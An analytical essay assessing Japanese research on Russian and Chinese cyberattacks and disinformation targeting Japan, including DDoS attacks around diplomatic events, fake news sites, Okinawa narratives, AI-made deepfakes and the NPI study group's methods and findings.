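Cyberattacks can support leaks and disinformation. Hackers can steal documents for others to leak, or take over a news site to publish a false story under a trusted name. A DDoS attack can silence a government while a rumour spreads. The NPI's slides for fiscal 2024 list all these methods. When one part of an operation helps another in this way, that is much better evidence of a common plan than the fact that they happened on the same date.

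The 2016 American election is the clearest example. Hackers stole more than 19,000 emails from the Democratic National Committee, and WikiLeaks and another site published them. The emails embarrassed the party's leadership, and its chair resigned. A US government report linked the theft to two groups connected with Russian intelligence. According to SPF's proposal, the same approach worked less well in France a year later. Hackers stole data from Emmanuel Macron's campaign but found no clear scandal, so the Russian side also made up stories.

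Osawa's Chinese example is from August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. DDoS attacks increased, and hackers altered public messages. Nagasako gave more detail in a September 2024 talk, reported in *サイバー戦・情報戦における生成AIの脅威* (Nakasone Peace Institute, 2024). Hackers broke into digital signs and displayed warnings against American involvement along with statements about "one China". The break-in and the message were the same act, so the connection between them doesn't depend on timing. Responsibility is harder to establish. Nagasako said the hacking appeared to come from China, but this does not show that the government ordered it. The link between the signs and the DDoS attacks also rests largely on timing.

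Russia does not always combine cyberattacks with disinformation. SPF's researchers saw Russian disinformation in both the 2016 Brexit referendum and the 2017 German election, but found no direct cyberattack in either. Osawa's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it describes something that Russia and China can do and sometimes have done.

### Attacks around diplomatic events

The NPI traces another part of the argument to Osawa's discussions with American researchers. They concluded that authoritarian states start from a narrative that favours them and use diplomatic events to spread it. Osawa applied this to Japan in *Cyberattacks and Disinformation Linked to Diplomatic Events* (2024).

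The best Japanese case is a conference on Ukraine's reconstruction held in Tokyo on 19 February 2024. Two false stories spread on X beforehand. One, presented with a composite photograph, was that the American diplomat Victoria Nuland had pressed Prime Minister Fumio Kishida for more money. It drew 700,000 views. The other was that President Joe Biden had ordered Kishida to spend 50 trillion yen on Ukraine and that Japanese taxes would rise. On the day of the conference, DDoS attacks hit the websites of the lower house, two industry associations and several companies.

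Both stories were about the subject of the conference, so they were linked to it by more than their dates. Osawa acknowledges that nobody has established whether Russia or pro-Russian groups spread them, but thinks the timing strongly suggests that the conference was the target. A simpler explanation is that Japanese opponents of the spending shared the stories without instructions from Moscow, since a meeting about paying for Ukraine's recovery was bound to annoy them. The NPI's slides attribute the photograph to a pro-Russian account, but an account's sympathies do not show who controls it. The slides also record an earlier peak in disinformation on 5 February, two weeks before the conference.

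The evidence on the cyberattacks is also inconsistent. Osawa writes that the pro-Russian group NoName057 claimed responsibility for the whole series on 13 February, six days before the attacks he describes. The slides describe that statement as a poll about DDoS attacks and divide the attacks among three groups. If NoName057 was asking its followers in advance whom to attack, that would be good evidence of planning, but it would not connect the hackers to the false stories.

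At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, leaders agreed to use frozen Russian assets to raise about 50 billion dollars for Ukraine. On 14 June, a system that certifies the Japanese government's digital signatures went down for more than 12 hours. Osawa blames the outage on a random subdomain attack, a form of DDoS attack on the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. The attackers look up huge numbers of made-up addresses under a real domain name until these servers fail, and then nobody can find the real site.

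The outage lasted from 16:17 until 05:08 the next morning, and an outside expert observed the attack from 16:17 until 05:10. This timing is strong evidence that the attack caused the outage, and it very probably did, although the Digital Agency did not announce a cause. Osawa also infers from the timing that the attack was retaliation for Japan's support for Ukraine, but the evidence for this is weak because he has only the date of the summit. NoName057 attacked Swiss government websites on the same day, before a peace conference in Switzerland, which makes a Russian link plausible but does not prove it.

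The summit is also a poor example of a joint operation, because Osawa does not identify any disinformation that accompanied the attack. The NPI's fiscal 2024 report mentions an AI-made video, circulated around the time of the summit, in which Donald Trump appeared to call Kishida a puppet of the globalists, but it gives no evidence linking the video to the outage.

Osawa uses timing even more loosely for the 2023 summit in Hiroshima. DDoS attacks on local governments, railways and power companies began in mid-March and continued until shortly before the meeting in May. He infers from this that a group close to the Kremlin was responsible, but almost any attack over two months will fall near some diplomatic event. An official quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Cyberattacks increased in Japan ahead of G7 meeting about AI risks* spoke only of a "possibility" that Japan was a target because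 it was the host.

The attacks of October 2024 show how the date of an attack can mislead analysts about its motive. They hit a political party's website as a general election campaign began, so an analyst who knew only the date would have suspected election interference. Pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks, and *Pro-Russian attackers carry out DDoS against state entities in Japan* (2024), a notice from Spain's cyber security institute, INCIBE, describes them as retaliation for military exercises by Japan and the United States. The two motives could both be true, but the date alone could not have revealed the second. Nobody claimed responsibility for the DDoS attacks on Japanese banks and other infrastructure around the following new year, and Yamamoto notes that public information does not identify the attackers.

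Osawa's 2024 article, like his 2013 essay, does not count the attacks and false stories in ordinary weeks. Data collected only around events cannot show how those periods differ from ordinary weeks, but they are useful for other purposes. For example, Chiyuki Aoi and colleagues gathered material around four events in 2023 to study how Russia and China target Japan's "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" policy.

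The Tokyo conference also features in *SNS時代の戦略兵器「陰謀論」*, a January 2025 book by Osawa, Nagasako and the intelligence historian Ken Kotani on conspiracy theories as a weapon. The book covers cognitive warfare in several countries, how China and Russia combine it with cyberattacks, and the psychology that makes people accept conspiracy theories. The NPI credits the analysis of the conference jointly to Osawa and Nagasako. It does not say who wrote which chapter, so the psychological argument in particular should not be attributed to Osawa alone.

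### AI-made content

Osawa discussed AI in the July 2024 talk, relying on a Microsoft report from that April. Microsoft had found Chinese groups using AI-made video, audio and memes to promote China's narratives in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. One group, which Microsoft calls Storm-1376, targeted Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections of January 2024. Osawa described it as affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party and said this was the first time a state actor had used AI content to influence an election abroad. That can only mean the first known case, since earlier fakes might have escaped detection.

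The other speaker that day, Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Advanced Science, said that people could still tell deepfake videos from real ones, and that fact-checkers had quickly exposed a fake during Taiwan's election. He expected that people would soon be unable to tell the difference without AI detection tools. His assessment dates from mid-2024, and video generators have improved a great deal since.

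Nagasako, who works in the IPA office that Osawa directs, added in September that generative AI makes information-manipulation attacks easier and more sophisticated. *Threat of Generative AI in Cyber and Information Warfare* (Nakasone Peace Institute, 2024) is the English account of her talk. Her point and the 2022 warning about translation suggest that AI helps foreign campaigns in Japan by writing natural Japanese and by supplying pictures that need little language.

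Osawa's study group noted in its fiscal 2024 report that disinformation often takes the form of AI-generated images and video. Adding video search to the group's database would have cost far more than its grant allowed, so the group planned to look for examples by hand.

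## Tracking foreign narratives in Japan's online media

Osawa's argument about diplomatic events rests on a handful of cases. The NPI study group he chairs has tried a more systematic approach, searching a large database of news and social media for the stories that Russia and China tell Japanese readers. The Foreign Ministry funded the work with a grant covering April 2023 to March 2026.

Most public information about the results comes from reports the NPI wrote to account for the grant, in which it assesses its own work. The NPI also gave the ministry a fuller report, which is not public, so outsiders cannot check much of the analysis.

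### The study group and its method

The group has ten members. Besides Osawa and Nagasako, they include Tsuchiya, who studies Chinese information warfare; Takahisa Kawaguchi of the risk consultancy Tokio Marine dR; and Dai Mochinaga, a cyber security specialist at the Shibaura Institute of Technology. Three people from the advertising group Dentsu also took part. The group studied Okinawa more than any other prefecture, but nobody in it lived there in fiscal 2024. The NPI had approached a researcher in Okinawa, who was unable to join.

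The project group did not meet until December 2023 because Osawa was so busy with writing, lectures and media appearances, according to the NPI's own report for fiscal 2023. Work on the database began in February 2024.

By fiscal 2024 the group had clearer questions. It asked which narratives, or storylines that a state promotes over time, Russia and China were spreading about Japan within Japan. It also asked whether they used false claims to strengthen these narratives, and whether such claims appeared around international political events.

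The analysts first chose outlets to follow, such as the Japanese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. Osawa suggested events to examine, including the Tokyo conference on Ukraine, the G7 summit and the September anniversary of the victory over Japan. The team then searched Meltwater Explore, a commercial database of news articles and social media posts from around the world. They compared the narratives they found, looked for false claims and tried to work out whether bots or influencers had spread them.

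Four people did this work: Hitotsubashi University doctoral student Ryohei Suzuki, Yohei Kawanishi and Mariko Yasue of the NPI, and research assistant Mai Maeda. According to the fiscal 2024 report, they spent about 440 hours on it in total, or roughly 14 working days each. The full group met eight times that year.

According to the NPI's slides for fiscal 2024, the fake video of Trump insulting Kishida first appeared on X on 29 April 2024. A copy went up on Instagram on 5 May, and the video took off on X a few hours later. It surged again on 11 June, two days before the G7 summit opened, with 3,700 posts. The NPI presents this as a deliberate campaign that seems to have targeted the summit. But the video had already spread widely in May, well before the summit. The timeline does not show who made the video, or whether somebody revived it on purpose in June or users simply found it topical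 again.

### The Ryukyu story

Okinawa was the centre of the Ryukyu kingdom, which paid tribute to China, until Japan annexed it in 1879. The United States governed the islands after the Second World War until 1972 and still has large bases there. Chinese media can draw heavily on this history in narratives about Okinawa.

In June 2023 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, prominently covered remarks by Xi Jinping about Ryukyu's historical ties to the Chinese province of Fujian. Chinese online media then carried a false story that Okinawa Prefecture had unofficially decided to go back to the name Ryukyu. Chinese-linked accounts outside China spread the story, and Taiwan was the first to notice. Yasue presented these findings to the group in June 2024.

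This is the group's clearest case, because it has a false claim that anyone can check, a likely trigger and a route by which the claim spread. It is less clear who invented the story. The order of events suggests that somebody took advantage of the newspaper's coverage, but the party need not have planned both the coverage and the story. The story may have been meant mainly for Chinese speakers, since Chinese-linked accounts spread it and Taiwan spotted it first, and the NPI's reports do not show that many Okinawans saw it.

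The study also suggested that China watches Japanese media and social media closely and shapes its stories about Okinawa accordingly. The NPI describes this only as a possibility.

### Fake news sites and Sputnik Japan

In February 2024 researchers at the University of Toronto exposed "Paperwall", a network of websites run from China that included Japanese-language news sites. The NPI team analysed articles on 14 fake sites aimed at Japan. In the first year, it found that the sites selectively ran false stories likely to divide Japan and South Korea, and that their coverage of Japan included the treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant and North Korean missiles.

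Suzuki continued the study in fiscal 2024, focusing on articles about Okinawa that appeared on more than one site. Such repetition may point to a common supplier. The number of articles on the sites had grown sevenfold in a year, and some made false claims about the United States and its forces.

The team also found that articles on the Chinese sites resembled those on Euromore, a site reportedly run by Russian intelligence. The NPI lists this among its discoveries of cooperation between China and Russia, and says that Western diplomats took a strong interest in it. However, similar articles are weak evidence of cooperation, because one site may have copied the other without permission, or both may have copied a third site.

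Kawanishi studied Sputnik's Japanese service and reported to the group in October 2024 and February 2025. He concluded that narratives convenient to Russia had taken hold in Japanese public debate, but the published reports contain no figures to support this. He also warned that Russia might use the 80th anniversary of the end of World War II for a campaign about history.

The fiscal 2024 slides describe Russia's method as winning over Japanese commentators whose opinions suit it and using their words to attract more sympathisers. It is hard to tell from posts alone whether Russia has recruited such people or merely quotes them. DFRLab's *Foreign narratives proliferate among Japanese X communities* (2024) used network analysis and found that a few prominent users, including the Chinese consul general in Osaka, led their own communities, while larger communities consisted of active independent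 users. Many people who spread a foreign narrative may therefore just agree with it.

### The final year

In fiscal 2025 the group discussed Okinawa, foreign influence in the upper house election and Chinese attempts to drive Japan and Taiwan apart. It has published little about its findings. The NPI's annual business report, *2025年度(令和7年度)事業報告*, mentions the group's meetings and a webinar but includes no findings. It also lists 49 papers and commentaries from across the institute, none of them credited to the group. By contrast, another NPI project under the same grant scheme, on Chinese hybrid warfare against Taiwan, published a final report and opened its database to the public. Osawa's group had promised policy recommendations and a tool for countering information warfare, which it may have delivered privately to the ministry.

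The Nakasone Peace Institute's *January 21, 2026 NPI Open Webinar* (2026) is the fullest public account of the final year. Osawa said at the webinar that Russia increasingly uses local influencers and AI-generated accounts that pose as local citizens, and amplifies their posts with AI-powered bots. He said China had begun to copy these methods and was running fake local news sites in about 30 countries, including Japan. He called for real-time analysis of such operations, like that done by the EU's diplomatic service, and for research into how AI could help.

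The new data came from Sakana AI, a company that treats defence and intelligence as its main business areas, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its analyst Junya Ishii presented a study of posts about relations between Japan and China. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told parliament that a crisis over Taiwan could become a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition under which Japan may use force to help an ally. According to the NPI's account of a December 2025 meeting, the company used AI to sort many posts by narrative and track each narrative over time.

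Posts criticising Japan's foreign and security policy surged only after 13 November, when China's vice foreign minister summoned the Japanese ambassador and demanded a retraction of Takaichi's remarks. Posts criticising China had risen sharply several days earlier, mainly because China's consul general in Osaka had insulted Takaichi on X.

Ishii's team thought this sequence could reveal how China tries to influence online debate. The delay suggests that the criticism followed Beijing's decision to escalate rather than the remarks themselves. But the summons was also major news, which could have prompted the posts. To show a coordinated campaign, the company would need evidence about the accounts behind the surge. The rise in criticism of China is easier to interpret, since the consul general's post plainly backfired.

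Sakana AI also tested a system for detecting disinformation. It correctly rejected a claim that Japan had said it would defend Taiwan, which anyone can check against Takaichi's words. It also rated Chinese government claims about worsening public safety in Japan and frequent crimes against Chinese people as very likely disinformation, partly because they differed from the Japanese authorities' announcements. Comparing claims with one side's announcements is a poor test in a dispute between two governments, because it assumes that side is right.

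### Falsehoods and selective facts

The group acknowledges that false claims are hard to find among huge numbers of posts because they are often embedded in otherwise true information. The lack of a video search makes them even harder to find.

That gap matters for Okinawa because a search of written posts could easily miss false claims spread by video. Asia News Network's *Videos plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan's 'Ryukyu belongs to China'* describes more than 100 videos that reused one Japanese influencer's footage with false subtitles supporting China's territorial claims. She had never mentioned Okinawa in the originals. The videos collected a million likes across several platforms, including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

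Maiko Ichihara, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, thinks that looking for falsehoods misses the larger problem of "malinformation", which presents true facts selectively to do harm. In *China's Malinformation Comes for Okinawa* (The Diplomat, 2025), she argues that Japanese users are relatively unlikely to repost outright lies and distrust anything they can easily trace to the Chinese government.

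Her example is a *People's Daily* report on protests in Okinawa after an American soldier sexually assaulted a teenage girl. The newspaper said that Okinawans were demanding a complete revision of the agreement governing US forces in Japan. It barely mentioned the crime and did not say that the protesters wanted the changes in order to prevent such assaults. Readers could conclude that Okinawans opposed the alliance itself. The protests and demands were real, so checking individual facts would do little to change that impression.

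Ichihara's argument is persuasive, and the group's experience supports it. Nagasako said at the January webinar that satirical cartoons can promote the idea of a militarising Japan without disinformation, and that they are still hard to detect. But the category of malinformation is easy to apply too broadly. Ichihara also applies it to the argument that NATO's expansion caused the war in Ukraine, which many Japanese media outlets repeated. Some people hold that view without any Russian influence, so a government that monitored malinformation could end up monitoring opinions.

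A Hitotsubashi University briefing from October 2025 examines false posts from Okinawa's 2018 election for governor that portrayed the candidate Denny Tamaki as having illicit ties to Beijing. Such posts can deepen divisions in Okinawa and encourage hatred of its people. A project that searches only for Russian and Chinese narratives would probably miss them.

### Effects on public opinion

None of the group's published results measures an effect on public opinion. The number of articles on a fake site shows how much its operators produce, and a post's reach shows roughly how many people might have seen it, but neither shows whether anyone believed the content. Tsuchiya similarly said at the webinar that large amounts of disinformation do not necessarily change behaviour and that it was difficult to call states' cognitive warfare a success so far.

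Such effects are hard to measure. Showing false stories to real users is ethically difficult, and surveys are prone to bias, according to a report published by the Internal Affairs Ministry. Still, researchers can study why people accept a narrative. A 2025 University of Tsukuba study found that Japanese people of differing ideologies accepted a pro-China account of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They did so largely because they disliked protests, which an analysis of posts would not have revealed.

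Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Fear of Influence Operations*, Bergh (2025), a Norwegian defence researcher, reports on interviews with 26 people on Okinawa's main island and Miyako Island in 2022 and 2023. Bergh had read that Chinese influence there was strong, but found little sign that people had adopted Chinese talking points. The interviewees relied mostly on local newspapers, television and radio. On Miyako, people in the fishing industry were very negative about China because the dispute over the Senkaku Islands kept them from fishing there. Some peace activists wanted things that would suit Beijing, but they had formed their views long before China began its social media campaigns.

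Bergh concludes that research and public debate tend to exaggerate the effect of these operations. Content costs almost nothing to produce, so a lot of it will get no engagement. This makes the sevenfold rise in articles on the fake sites less significant.

A sample of 26 is too small to rule out an effect on some groups, and people may not know what has influenced them. The interviews also took place before the 2023 Ryukyu story and the much larger campaign that followed Takaichi's remarks. During that campaign, the *Global Times*, a Chinese party-affiliated newspaper, published an editorial questioning Japan's sovereignty over Okinawa, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school. However, early signs of the reaction fit Bergh's findings. Taipei Times (2026) published an account of Okinawans feeling discomfort and even displeasure at China's behaviour.

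### Briefings and media work

The group gave 21 briefings in fiscal 2024. Seven were for the Cabinet Secretariat, five for the Defence Ministry, four for the Foreign Ministry, four for parliament and political parties, and one for a private organisation. Foreign Ministry staff could also attend most of the group's meetings, and some signed up from embassies abroad. At a public webinar in December 2024, 38 of the 100 participants came from the Foreign Ministry.

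The group's web page received only about 800 visits that year, though this was the most of any of the NPI's seven ministry-funded groups. Press and broadcast coverage reached many more people. Osawa features in all 13 items on the NPI's list of this coverage, which include a BS Fuji television discussion, an NHK radio programme and a Reuters report. Two items appear to be the same article in different regional newspapers, and several are about cyber defence or undersea cables rather than disinformation. The NPI admitted after the first year that it had not had time to find out whether its publications influenced international opinion.

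In its interim evaluation for fiscal 2024, the Foreign Ministry gave the project an A in three categories (new findings, research and policy advice) and a B in seven others, including all three on outreach. It published no reasons for the grades. The ministry funded the project and was one of the main users of its briefings, so its approval shows that officials found the work useful but does not show that the findings are correct.

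On 30 March 2026 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation posted a video of a seminar on foreign influence operations that looked back at the lower house election. Its cyber security site does not name the speakers. Osawa is a research fellow on the programme, so he may well have been involved, but this is unconfirmed. Suzuki writes the programme's newsletter on information and cognitive warfare.

### Japan's institutions in 2026

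Before 2026, several government bodies shared the work of countering foreign disinformation. According to Ichihara, the foreign and defence ministries collected information, the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office analysed it, and the Cabinet Secretariat handled public communication. Under the law of May 2026, the new National Intelligence Council directs intelligence work and the National Intelligence Bureau replaces the research office.

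This gives Japan a clearer chain of command but does not settle how the government should respond to a campaign once it has found one. Ushiwaka wrote in July 2026 that arrangements for a joint government response were not yet firm and that preparations for false stories spreading on social media were inadequate. Ichihara doubts that officials are the right people to write the response. She argues that government agencies may be able to trace an operation to its source, but that the media and non-profit groups are better at telling true stories that move people. She suggests that the state could support such groups with grants while keeping enough distance that nobody can dismiss them as propaganda tools.
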